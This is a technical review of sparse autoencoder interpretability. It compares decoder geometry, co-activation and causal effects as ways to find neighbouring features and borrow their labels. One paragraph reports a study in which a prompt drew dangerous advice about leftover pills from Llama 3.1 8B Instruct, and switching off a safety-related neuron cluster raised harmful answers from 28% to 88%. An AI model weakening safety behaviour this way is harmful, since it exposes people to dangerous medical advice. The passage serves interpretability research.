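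Freezing attention leaves out any effect a feature has by changing attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and offered three dates, with 1945 as option B. The graph linked the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model recognised the right date. Further work found three "correct answer" features, and interventions showed that they were crucial. These features probably act mainly by directing attention to the right option, so a causal profile taken from the graph would omit their main effect. ADAG has the same limitation, because it also ignores how neurons change attention patterns. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since developed a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and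 to add these to attribution graphs.

Most of the computation happens before anyone compares two features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, takes about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with 2 million features, and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model with 5 million. Tracing neurons avoids this training. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition prompts in about six hours on four chips, or roughly nine chip-seconds per prompt. Deleting features one at a time scales much worse. A dictionary of 16,384 features, with 100 passages for each, requires over 1.6 million separate runs of the model.

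## How can one feature have three different nearest neighbours?

Decoder geometry, co-activation and causal connectivity don't mathematically have to give a feature the same nearest neighbour. The following example uses invented numbers for which all three give different neighbours.

### A constructed example

Suppose activations have only four dimensions and a feature T has no label. We could base its label on one of three labelled features: S, a sibling from the same family of features; P, a partner from the same phrase; or C, a feature with the same consequences. We run the model on 1,000 tokens.

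| Feature | Decoder direction | Tokens it fires on | Tokens shared with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 50 | |
| S | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | 50 | 0 |
| P | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 50 | 40 |
| C | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 50 | 5 |

The model then turns the activation into scores (logits) for two possible next tokens. The first score weights the four coordinates by (1, −1, 0, 1), and the second weights them by (0, 1, 1, 0). Adding one unit of a feature changes each score by the dot product of the feature's decoder direction with that score's weights. S raises the first score by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the second by 0.6. T raises the first score by 1 and doesn't change the second, so its effect is (1, 0).

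| Compared with T | Decoder cosine | Phi | Effect on the two scores | Cosine between effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | **0.8** | −0.05 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.32 |
| P | 0 | **0.79** | (0, 1) | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.05 | (1, 0) | **1** |

S is the nearest neighbour by decoder cosine, P by co-activation and C by effect.

S has a high decoder cosine with T because most of what it writes lies along T's direction. The smaller remaining part makes its effect different by lowering the first score and raising the second. If neither score depended on the second coordinate, the effect of S would be (0.8, 0), and S would tie with C at a cosine of 1.

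S can also be inactive on every token where T is active, even though their decoder directions are similar, because S's encoder can point in a different direction from its decoder. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that, in an SAE for text embeddings, the cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder directions averaged 0.57 and tended to be lower for features with a close decoder neighbour.

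P's phi is high because the phrase is common in the sampled text. C has the same effect as T because the first score weights the first and fourth coordinates equally, so the two features can't be told apart from the output. C and T share five tokens, compared with 2.5 expected by chance.

Copying a neighbour's labels to T causes different errors depending on the neighbour. An accurate trigger label for C would be wrong on 45 of T's 50 tokens, although C's effect label would fit T exactly. P's trigger label would be right on 40 of the 50, so it would do well in a test of when T fires, even though P and T affect different scores.

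We could instead demand that a neighbour match in both direction and firing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives a formula for how far two features differ in what they add to a layer, relative to the size of what the first one adds:

$$\text{error}=1+r^2-2rc\rho .$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' lists of activation strengths across all tokens, and $r$ is the norm of the second list divided by the norm of the first. Li uses the formula to compare features from separately trained SAEs, but it also holds within one dictionary. If our four features always fire at strength 1, $r$ is 1, and $\rho$ is 0 for S, 0.8 for P and 0.1 for C. The product $c\rho$ is 0 for all three, so each has an error of 2. Li's cutoff for a match is an error of 0.25, which requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.875 when $r=1$, so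 none of T's three nearest neighbours is a match.

Li also compared features that share only a decoder direction. Li copied SAEs for image models, keeping every decoder direction but shuffling the encoders among the features. Each original feature and its counterpart in the copy then had a decoder cosine of 1, but deleting one never had nearly the same effect on the model's output as deleting the other.

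Two real features can be similar by every measure. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows a pair from two GPT-2 dictionaries with a decoder cosine of 0.99. Both features fire strongly on the same inputs and promote similar tokens, so any label that is right for one should be right for the other.

### Split siblings

Anthropic researchers described a clear case in an early article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online interpretability journal. For a one-layer language model, a dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, which writes computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three, including one that fires mainly on letters in base64 strings and another that fires mainly on digits.

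These two features promote largely the same next tokens, but the digit feature promotes digits much less. The researchers attribute this to tokenization. Two adjacent digits normally form a single token, so another digit is unlikely to follow a single-digit token. Labelling the letter feature "digits in base64" would misstate what triggers it, and giving the digit feature the letter feature's effect label would omit the one clear difference in what they promote.

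The third feature at first seemed to follow no rule, but it turned out to respond to base64 strings that encode readable text. The topic label "base64" fits all three features, but someone who borrowed that label and looked no further would have missed this.

Siblings can also differ mainly in their effects. In a still larger dictionary for the same model, a feature for abstract algebra and topology promotes "quotient" and "subgroup" after "the", while one for gravitation and field theory promotes "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The researchers conjecture that related features have similar directions because they need to have similar effects on the output. For example, several features that fire on full stops in different contexts would all need to promote a space and a capital letter. If so, the part of an effect label that siblings share is probably the least specific.

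Even siblings with similar encoder directions may not fire together. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two features in a Gemma Scope dictionary whose encoders both align with a probe for words starting with L. One fires on tokens starting with a lowercase l and the other on tokens starting with a capital L, so they don't fire on the same token.

### Partners in a phrase

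Features for the parts of a phrase or compound can fire together constantly but mean different things. *PolySAE* (2026) uses "Starbucks" as an example. An ordinary SAE either has a feature for the company or represents it as the sum of a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature. A passage about drinking coffee under the stars could activate the same two features, and the sum wouldn't distinguish it from the company name. Copying the label "coffee" to the "star" feature would then mislabel every text about astronomy. *PolySAE* adds terms to the decoder for combinations of features, so a compound can contribute something its parts don't.

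Features that activate together can represent different aspects of the same word. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Clarke and colleagues found clusters in which one feature seems to mark a grammatical or spelling difference and the others fire on particular words. In one cluster, the shared feature appears to separate "German" from "Germans", and does the same for other nationalities. Similar clusters separate words ending in "-ist" from those ending in "-ism", and British from American spelling. A feature for Germans and a feature for grammatical number can both be active on the same token, but "German" would be a bad label for the number feature.

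Another GPT-2 cluster has five features that fire inside the random-looking strings at the end of social media links. Which of them are active, and how strongly, depends on how far into the string the token is. The exception is one feature that fires mostly on lowercase letters. The label "strings in web links" can safely be copied between features in this cluster, but "lowercase letters" can't, even though the feature it describes meets the same co-activation cutoff as the rest.

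### Detecting a word and promoting it

According to Ameisen and colleagues, the easiest features to label are those that respond to a specific token and those that promote one. Both kinds can be labelled with just the word. The one-layer model has a feature that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". Another feature could detect that "19" after it appears. If we give the first feature's label to the second, we confuse a prediction with an observation and get the position wrong by one token.

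As with "Tuesday" and "March", co-activation depends on the window. If one feature fires only on the token just before the "19" and the other only on the "19" itself, they never fire on the same token, but their phi measured across passages can be 1. A causal graph may also link them closely. In the acronym prompt from the last section, the "Analytics" features affect the answer "DAG" mostly through later features that promote "A", "DA" or "DAG".

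Liu and Deng separate the two roles by giving each feature two lists of scores over the vocabulary. The first measures how closely each token's embedding (the vector with which the model first represents it) aligns with the feature's encoder direction, and so indicates which tokens activate the feature. The second measures how strongly the feature promotes each token as the next one. "19" should be near the top of the first list for the detector and near the top of the second for the predictor. We would find such a pair by comparing one feature's first list with the other's second list, because comparing the same list for both features could miss it.

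### The same trigger with opposite effects

Arora and colleagues often saw pairs of neurons in ADAG's traces that had similar causes but pushed the output in opposite directions, so their clustering penalises such pairs. We shouldn't expect these pairs to have opposite decoder directions within one SAE. Two opposite vectors active on the same token would partly cancel, and training could get the same reconstruction with less total activation by weakening both. Perpendicular directions are more plausible. In the constructed example, a feature with the direction (0, 1, 0, 0) would have the effect (−1, 1). Its decoder cosine with T is 0, but the cosine between their effects is −0.71. If this feature fired on all of T's tokens, it would be T's nearest neighbour by co-activation.

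Relying on a label is riskiest when it sounds as if it describes an effect. Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. Two of the neuron clusters that ADAG found are labelled "pills safety redirect" and "medication safety deflection", which most readers would take for synonyms. Switching off the first cluster raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, while switching off the second reduced it to zero. Either label might describe the topic of both clusters, but it would be reckless to use one cluster's label to predict the effect of changing the other.

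Opposite decoder directions are more typical of features that exclude each other. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) constructs artificial data with such pairs, which form opposite ends of a scale. An ordinary SAE, whose activations can't be negative, learns a separate feature for each end. The proposed design needs only one feature, whose sign shows which end is present. When one end's label is used to describe the other, only the name of the scale can safely be copied.

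But a negative correlation between effects isn't always evidence of opposite roles. The *Transformer Circuits Thread* researchers compared features from two one-layer models trained from different random seeds. Both features in one pair fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and predict the full stop that follows. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the vocabulary are negatively correlated.

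The full stop is the only token that both features promote strongly. Thousands of tiny and probably irrelevant effects on other tokens determine the rest of the correlation. Suppose two features both raise the same token's score by 5, and change the scores of 50,000 other tokens by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected correlation is only 0.002, and chance can easily make it negative. The researchers avoided this problem by multiplying a feature's activation on each token by its effect on the token that actually came next. For the *PLOS ONE* pair, copying the label would have been correct.

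### A general feature and the one that absorbed it

In the toy absorption experiment, the parent and child features never fired together, but their decoder cosine was 0.71. A real pair may be much harder to find. Chanin and colleagues examined a feature in the fourth layer of Gemma-2-2B that fires on most tokens starting with S. It does not fire on "short", where a feature for variants of that word fires instead.

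Chanin and colleagues trained a probe to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with it, about a fifth of the general feature's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as the general feature normally would, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. On prompts that asked for the word's first letter, deleting the "short" feature affected the answer far more than deleting any other feature. When they removed the S component from its decoder direction before deleting the feature, the effect disappeared.

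If the two decoder directions share nothing except the S component, their cosine is about 0.6 × 0.12, or 0.07. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that size the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of 0.08 with a given feature. The pair would therefore be missing from a list of decoder neighbours, and it would be missing from a co-activation list too. The two features' shared effect shows up only in a test on spelling. On prompts about length or height, the "short" feature presumably has other effects.

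If someone does find the pair, they can copy only the general label, as with the weekday and Tuesday features. That label, "starts with S", leaves out most of what the "short" feature is for.

Researchers disagree about whether larger dictionaries solve this. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) proves for a pair of features that L1 and TopK sparsity both favour absorption when reconstruction is equally good, and proposes a training term that makes feature use more consistent across samples in a batch. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and they doubt that changing the size or sparsity is enough. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic, arguing that a parent lost when a dictionary grows should return when it grows further, provided the sparsity is suitable.

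Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. SAEs of the two largest sizes were best at recovering features at every level of hierarchies of prefixes, places and species. In some cases, recovery of a parent did get worse before it improved as the SAEs grew. This is encouraging, but a parent can be recognisable overall and still fail to activate for some of its children, and SAEs for whole-text embeddings may behave differently from SAEs for single tokens. The results at least suggest that some pairs of features that look unrelated in a medium-sized dictionary become an ordinary parent and child, active together, in a much larger one.

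### The same role in different layers

Models often represent the same thing in several layers. Clarke and colleagues found a cluster for "one of", "some of" and "all of" in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and a similar one in layer 18. Features like these probably fire on the same tokens, but their decoder directions don't have to match, because the layers in between can write the same information in a different direction.

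*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) pairs features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using only the SAEs' weights. It compares matching by encoders, by decoders and by both. Matching became harder when the SAEs had more than about 100 active features per token. A match in the weights only suggests that two features play the same role. Cao and colleagues, whose work Li describes, test matches between layers of a language model much more directly, by replacing one feature with the other.

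A trigger label that fits a feature in one layer may not fit its counterpart in another, because later layers have had more opportunity to use context. For example, an early feature might fire on every "bank" while its later counterpart fires only on banks that lend money, so the later label would miss the early feature's firing on riverbanks. Effect labels need similar care, because the early feature may influence the output only by activating the later one. Deleting either could then change the answer in the same way, even though only the later feature promotes the answer directly.

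### What may be copied

The table shows what to expect from each signal. Most entries are inferred from how the pattern arises and from the individual cases above, because large samples of measured pairs are lacking. "Co-activation" means phi on the same token, and "near zero" includes the slightly negative values of rare features that never fire together.

| Pattern | Decoder cosine | Co-activation | Similarity of effects | What may be copied |
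|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies in two dictionaries | High | High | High | The whole label |
| Split siblings | High | Near zero | Moderate or high | The topic, and the general part of the effect |
| Partners in a phrase | Low | High | Low | The topic of the phrase |
| Detector and promoter of one word | Varies | Near zero (high by passage) | Low for direct effects | The word as a topic, without its role |
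| Same trigger, opposite effects | Low | High | Negative | The trigger |
| Opposite ends of one scale | Negative | Near zero if both are rare, otherwise negative | Negative | The name of the scale |
| General feature and the one that absorbed it | Low to high | Near zero | High for the shared property, otherwise low | The general label to the specific feature, as a partial description |
| Same role in different layers | Varies | High | High if indirect effects count | The topic, and the trigger after a check on context |
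| Different triggers, same effect (T and C) | Low | Near zero | High | The effect |

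## Do decoder geometry and co-activation pick the same neighbours?

Suvorikova and colleagues proved that decoder similarity and activation similarity don't constrain each other, so any agreement between them in a trained dictionary must come from the data or the training. Researchers have looked for agreement by splitting a whole dictionary into a few large groups and by matching near-copies of the same feature. Borrowing a label depends on a feature's few nearest neighbours, a scale between those two, and there is much less evidence about them.

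### Lobes in Gemma-2-2b

Li, Michaud and colleagues tested whether features that fire in the same documents also have similar decoder directions. They used an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b with about 16,000 features, of which an average of 41 are active per token. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, using at most 1,024 tokens of each, and recorded which features fired in each block of 256 tokens.

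They used these records to score every pair of features with each of the five co-occurrence measures described earlier. They then divided the dictionary into "lobes" by spectral clustering, the method ADAG applies to neurons. The clustering did not use the decoder directions. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five measures.

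Li, Michaud and colleagues compared the lobes with decoder geometry in two ways:

1. They clustered the features again, this time by decoder cosine, and calculated the adjusted mutual information between the two clusterings. This number is 1 if the clusterings are identical and averages 0 if they match only by chance.
2. They trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, and tested it on the other 20%. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which gives each lobe equal weight whatever its size.

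Phi matched geometry best on both tests. The chance baseline came from shuffling the cluster labels in the first test and from replacing the decoder directions with random ones in the second. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above chance.

### What 954 standard deviations means

These figures show that a link exists, but not that it is strong. The standard deviation here describes how much the score varies from one shuffle to the next, and with 16,384 features it varies very little. For two independent clusterings of $N$ features into $k$ equal groups, the standard deviation of the adjusted mutual information is roughly

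$$\frac{(k-1)\sqrt{2}}{2N\ln k}.$$

With two groups, one standard deviation is about 0.00006, so 954 standard deviations amount to a score of 0.06. Two clusterings with that score would agree on about 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance. With ten groups, 954 standard deviations would be a score of 0.16. These scores are illustrations, not the ones Li, Michaud and colleagues obtained, but they show that two clusterings can disagree about a large share of the features even when the result is hundreds of standard deviations from chance.

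The number of standard deviations from chance also grows with the size of the dictionary. If the clusterings agreed equally well in a dictionary four times as large, that number would be about four times as high.

The classifier's 74 standard deviations are in different units, so they don't mean the second link is weaker. If there were ten equal lobes and about 3,300 test features, 74 standard deviations above chance would mean an accuracy of roughly 49%, compared with 10% for guessing. That would be a substantial link, though the classifier would still misclassify about half the features.

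Lobes are also far too large to be neighbourhoods. The three lobes in this dictionary average about 5,500 features each, and all the features in a lobe could share only a label as broad as "code and mathematics". A classifier can succeed by finding one direction along which code features differ slightly from prose features, even if few features have their closest neighbours in their own lobe.

### Do the closest features by cosine also fire together?

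An appendix by Li, Michaud and colleagues is more relevant to labels. For each feature, they found the $k$-th nearest neighbour by decoder cosine, for several values of $k$, and calculated the pair's phi coefficient. They also paired each feature with a random one for comparison. Pairs with higher cosines had higher phi coefficients, but the pattern was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12.

One possible reason is that many early features respond to a single token, and directions in layer 0 partly reflect what the token looks like. Li, Michaud and colleagues compared pairs of related words and found that the main difference between the words' layer 0 activations reflected word length. Two features might therefore be close in layer 0 because their words are equally long, which has little to do with whether the words appear in the same documents.

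Even in layer 12, the pattern doesn't mean that the two signals pick the same neighbours. Suppose a feature's nearest neighbour by cosine has a phi of 0.1 with it, while random features have a phi of about 0. A hundred other features could still have a phi above 0.1. A more direct measure would compare the two lists:

$$\text{overlap}_k(i)=\frac{|G_k(i)\cap C_k(i)|}{k},$$

where $G_k(i)$ is the set of feature $i$'s $k$ nearest neighbours by decoder cosine and $C_k(i)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest by phi. For ten neighbours in a dictionary of 16,384 features, the average by chance is 0.0006. An average of 0.06 would be a hundred times that, yet more than nine in ten neighbours would differ. Anyone with the dictionary and the co-occurrence counts could calculate this overlap, but it doesn't seem to have made its way into the literature.

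### Near-copies in two GPT-2 dictionaries

*Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic article that described the base64 features, compared features by "masked activation cosine similarity". This is the cosine between two features' lists of activation strengths, with some tokens masked out. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, explain it as essentially a measure of how much two features activate on the same data.

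The choice of mask can change the similarity a lot. In the earlier Tuesday example, suppose both features have strength 1 whenever they fire. The cosine between their lists is 0.32 over all tokens, but 1 if the mask keeps only the tokens on which the Tuesday feature fires, so with that mask a broad feature looks identical to a narrow one.

Bussmann and Leask used decoder cosine instead, because it takes much less computation and correlated highly with the older measure for similar features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues later measured this correlation in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using two dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. Among pairs of features with a decoder cosine above 0.5, a linear fit between decoder cosine and activation similarity accounted for 87% of the variation (R² = 0.87).

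This is the strongest agreement that anyone has reported between the two signals, but it may not hold inside a single dictionary. Bussmann and Leask found that the smallest GPT-2 dictionary has one feature for weekdays, while a dictionary of 49,152 features has one for each day. The weekday feature's direction seemed close to the average of the day features' directions. Suppose the seven days are equally common and any two day features have a decoder cosine of 0.8:

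| Pair | Dictionaries | Decoder cosine | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday feature and a near-copy | Different | 1 | 1 |
| Weekday feature and Tuesday feature | Different | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Tuesday feature and Wednesday feature | Same | 0.80 | 0 |

Many features in one dictionary have near-copies in another dictionary for the same layer, and these pairs score high on both decoder cosine and co-activation. Near-copies are rarer within a single dictionary, so more of its high-cosine pairs will be related features, such as those for Tuesday and Wednesday, which never fire on the same token and so score low on co-activation.

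Near-copies can also produce a high coefficient by themselves. Suppose half the pairs are near-copies with a decoder cosine of 0.97 and an activation similarity of 0.95. The other half have cosines spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7 and activation similarities spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, with no relation between the two. The coefficient for all the pairs is 0.91, although cosine does not predict activation similarity in the second half. The real data could have a similar shape. Leask and colleagues matched each feature in the larger dictionary to its closest counterpart in the smaller one, and found a cluster of very close matches and a long tail of weaker ones.

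The dictionaries were also small, with one or two features per dimension, compared with about seven in the Gemma dictionary that Li, Michaud and colleagues used. When a dictionary has more features per dimension, more of them split, which produces more siblings.

### Below a cosine of 0.5

Nearly all pairs of features have a decoder cosine below 0.5. If every feature in a dictionary of 16,384 had ten neighbours above that value, those pairs would make up only 0.06% of all pairs.

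A feature's nearest neighbour may not be close to it. The larger GPT-2 dictionary has a feature for "make sure", and its nearest matches in the smaller dictionary are a feature for "suggest", "note" and "report" (cosine 0.35), one for "surely" and "probably" (0.30) and one for "protect" and "security" (0.30). These are plausible associations, but none of the three labels describes "make sure". Of the larger dictionary's 1,536 features, 657 similarly had no match above 0.7.

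Bussmann and Leask tested that cutoff by adding the larger dictionary's features to the smaller one, one at a time. Of the 657 features without a close match, 628 improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. But 281 of the 879 features with a match above 0.7 also improved it. Bussmann and Leask call the cutoff somewhat arbitrary, and the later paper used 0.4 for the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

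Another comparison, from 2024, gives a much less tidy picture. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Ye and colleagues trained one SAE on embeddings of astronomy abstracts and another on embeddings of computer science abstracts. They took a family of machine-learning features from the astronomy SAE and found the closest match for each by decoder cosine in the computer science SAE. These are five of the eight pairs:

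| Astronomy feature | Closest computer science feature | Decoder cosine | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neural networks | Artificial neural networks | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Generative adversarial networks | Generative adversarial networks | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian processes | Gaussian processes in machine learning | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Regression analysis | Regression techniques and applications | 0.81 | 0.53 |
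| Automation and machine learning | Automation in computational processes | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Across all eight pairs, the coefficient of determination is about 0.31. Eight pairs from one family are too few for a firm conclusion, and training on different subjects may have weakened the correlation. Still, the three pairs with cosines around 0.6 have activation similarities ranging from almost zero to 0.54, so a cosine in this range poorly predicts how often two features fire together.

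O'Neill and colleagues also found ten pairs of features whose labels had little in common, although their decoder cosines were above 0.95 and their activation similarities averaged 0.91. One pair is labelled "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations". Perhaps both features respond to parts of a larger structure, and the labelling model described each using terms from the abstracts it saw. If so, the problem is in the labels, and neither similarity could have revealed it.

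### Families that don't show up in the decoder

O'Neill and colleagues also looked for groups of features within a single dictionary, starting from co-activation. They divided each pair's co-occurrence count by how often one of the features fires, dropped scores below 0.1, and kept only the strongest links that connect the features without forming a loop. They pointed each link from the more common feature, the "parent", to the rarer one, the "child", and called a parent and its children a feature family.

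In the astronomy SAEs, a parent typically fired with its children about 7 to 12 times as often as the children fired with one another, compared with 1.2 to 3.5 times in the computer science SAEs. Where this ratio is high, co-activation picks out parents and children as neighbours but misses siblings, which decoder cosine may well find.

O'Neill and colleagues looked for similar structure in the decoder directions by reordering the decoder matrix with two methods that should place related features side by side, but they saw no meaningful blocks or clusters. This is a fairly weak test, because the typical family has only five to seven features and the dictionaries have thousands. Comparing the average decoder cosine within families with the average between families would be more sensitive.

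*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) compares decoder geometry with co-activation in SAEs trained on Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. Features that activate together form clear modules, but the average decoder cosine between features is 0.0007. The average is higher for pairs in the same module than for pairs in different modules, but only by 0.075 standard deviations of the individual cosines. If the cosines follow a bell curve, a random pair from the same module has a higher cosine than a random pair from different modules only about 52% of the time.

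Such a weak link could also appear highly significant in a statistical test. A dictionary of 2,048 features has about two million pairs. If a tenth of those pairs share a module and we treat the pairs as independent, a gap of 0.075 is more than 30 standard errors from zero.

The averages could still hide some close neighbours. In a module of 100 features, giving every feature one neighbour at a cosine of 0.3 raises the average by only 0.003. The biological result is good evidence against a strong link across whole modules, but it doesn't rule out overlap between the two measures' closest few features.

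One reason for the mismatch is that the encoder determines when a feature fires, and in one of O'Neill and colleagues' SAEs the encoder and decoder directions had an average cosine of only 0.57. Competition between features also weakens the link. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a TopK SAE can learn a correct decoder direction for a feature whose encoder score is almost never high enough for it to fire. Such a feature has sensible geometric neighbours but hardly any co-activation.

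### Why should they agree at all?

The early theory of superposition gives little reason to expect related features to lie close together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks with more features than dimensions. When the features were independent and equally important, the networks spread the feature directions out evenly, because overlap between directions causes errors. Correlations between features changed this arrangement, and some correlated features merged into one.

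Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that overlap can be useful when features occur together. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out words such as "the", and recorded which of them appeared in each passage. They then trained a small network to compress each record into $m$ numbers and reconstruct it. If $f_i$ is 1 when word $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the word's direction, the reconstruction is

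$$\hat f_i=\text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j+b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is interference from other words. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Suppose "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.6 and a dot product of 0.4 with "December", and the offset $b_i$ is zero. When both words are present, the overlap helps by raising the reconstruction for "Christmas" from 0.6, its value when "Christmas" appears alone, to exactly 1. When "December" appears alone, the network wrongly outputs 0.4 for "Christmas". A negative offset can remove this error, but it also weakens the true signal.

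The overlap helps on balance if the two words appear together often enough. Without the ReLU, the network's best solution is principal component analysis. The dot products between word vectors then follow the words' correlations in the data, so co-activation directly shapes the geometry.

The trained ReLU networks behaved similarly when they had few dimensions. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters for verbs, proper names, sports and other categories. The months formed a circle, because January appears with February and December more often than with August. For 81% of the test passages that mention "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better from the whole passage than from the word alone.

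The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. The penalty favours overlap because keeping 10,000 words apart requires a total squared length of about 10,000, while the solution based on correlations requires only about $m$. Developers also train language models with weight decay, so it could plausibly explain the agreement in Gemma.

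This explanation also predicts that the agreement will vary within one model. As Prieto and colleagues enlarged the network, the months became nearly perpendicular while the Roman numerals still overlapped in an orderly way. A cosine search would find the numerals but miss the months, even though the months still appear together in the text as before.

Geometry can also arise without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction between pairs of US cities, with each pair appearing only once. The network learned the cities' coordinates, so cities that are close on the map have similar representations, although nothing in the data makes them appear together. A shared label such as "cities in the north-west" would be correct, but co-activation would not reveal it.

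These networks are far simpler than language models, and their directions are part of the network itself. An SAE's decoder directions are estimates of a model's directions, and training the SAE can strengthen or weaken the link between decoder directions and co-activation.

### How SAE training changes the link

Decoder geometry and co-activation may pick the same neighbours because of an error in the SAE. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features and varied how many SAE features could be active at once. When this number was too high or too low, the SAEs mixed correlated features into the same decoder directions. The average absolute cosine between decoder directions was lowest when the number was correct. If a real SAE has the wrong setting, the decoder direction of its "Christmas" feature might include some of the "December" direction, even where the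 model represents the two separately.

Other training methods are designed to weaken the link between decoder similarity and co-activation. For each active feature, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) finds the most similar feature active on the same sample and penalises the pair if their cosine is above a set margin. Close pairs in such a dictionary will therefore mostly be features that don't fire together. The one-at-a-time SAEs in *From Flat to Hierarchical* also allow such pairs, whereas ordinary SAEs favour perpendicular directions throughout the dictionary. A link measured in a Gemma Scope dictionary may be absent or reversed in dictionaries trained by either of these methods.

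### The answer depends on scale

Across thousands of features, decoder geometry and co-activation agree well enough to separate code from prose, so their agreement at that scale supports only a very broad topic label. They agree best on pairs of near-copies, where one feature's whole label usually fits the other, but the two features are usually in different dictionaries.

Most label borrowing inside one dictionary falls between these extremes. *Llama Scope* (2024), which introduced SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, started with a feature for harmful historical events and collected 36 features with the most similar decoder directions from three dictionaries. All 36 fired on texts about wars, pandemics, natural disasters or similar events. A topic label would fit all of them, but a trigger label such as "pandemics" would not. The developers chose this cluster themselves, and they warn that cosine similarity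 doesn't directly measure similarity of meaning.

For groups of this size, whether decoder geometry and co-activation agree can depend on the window used to count co-activation. Features for pandemics and wars may often fire in the same 256-token block but rarely on the same token. If their decoder directions are similar, the two signals would agree under Li, Michaud and colleagues' method but disagree under Leask and colleagues'. The block is the better window for passing on a topic, but we need the single token for a trigger label. For trigger labels, siblings with similar decoder directions are the pairs most likely to mislead us.

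## Do decoder geometry and co-activation predict causal effects?

If decoder geometry or co-activation predicted causal effects well, researchers could often skip measuring those effects directly, which takes more compute. To test this, researchers usually take two features from successive points in a model, switch off the earlier one and record how the later one changes.

These experiments test edges, and they show how much decoder geometry and co-activation, which are easy to compute, each differ from a causal measurement. But an edge can join features that need different labels, such as "Dallas" and "Texas". The experiments don't test whether two features in one dictionary have similar causal profiles, or whether their labels agree.

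### Does co-activation predict effects?

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) compared features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small on 10 million tokens. It used four measures of co-activation: the Jaccard score, the Pearson correlation between activation strengths, sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's firings on which the later feature also fires, and necessity is the share of the later feature's firings on which the earlier one also fires. Comparing sufficiency with necessity shows which feature is broader, as the counts did for the Tuesday and weekday features.

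For each of the four measures, Balcells and colleagues sampled about 1,100 feature pairs covering the whole range of scores. They set the earlier feature to zero, left the rest of the activation unchanged, and recorded the average change in the later feature. Pairs with higher scores had larger effects on average under all four measures, but the link was weakest for Jaccard. The researchers call the measures "at least weak indicators" of the causal effect.

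The test could have missed some effects, because when two earlier features can each activate a later one, removing just one may seem to change nothing. It also measured changes in raw activation strength, which varies widely between features, so features with large activations could dominate the averages.

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for features that act in combination. They trained three SAEs around layer 8 of Pythia-160M and searched for triples made up of:

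- a state feature $s$, from the residual stream before the layer
- an update feature $u$, from the output of the layer's MLP
- a target feature $t$, from the residual stream after the layer.

For example, a state feature for French text and an update feature for animals might together activate a target feature for French animal names. To find such triples, Droste and colleagues ran the model on 20 million tokens and gave each candidate an interaction score. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

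$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t\mid s,u]-\mathbb{E}[z_t\mid s]-\mathbb{E}[z_t\mid u]+\mathbb{E}[z_t]}{\text{std}(z_t)},$$

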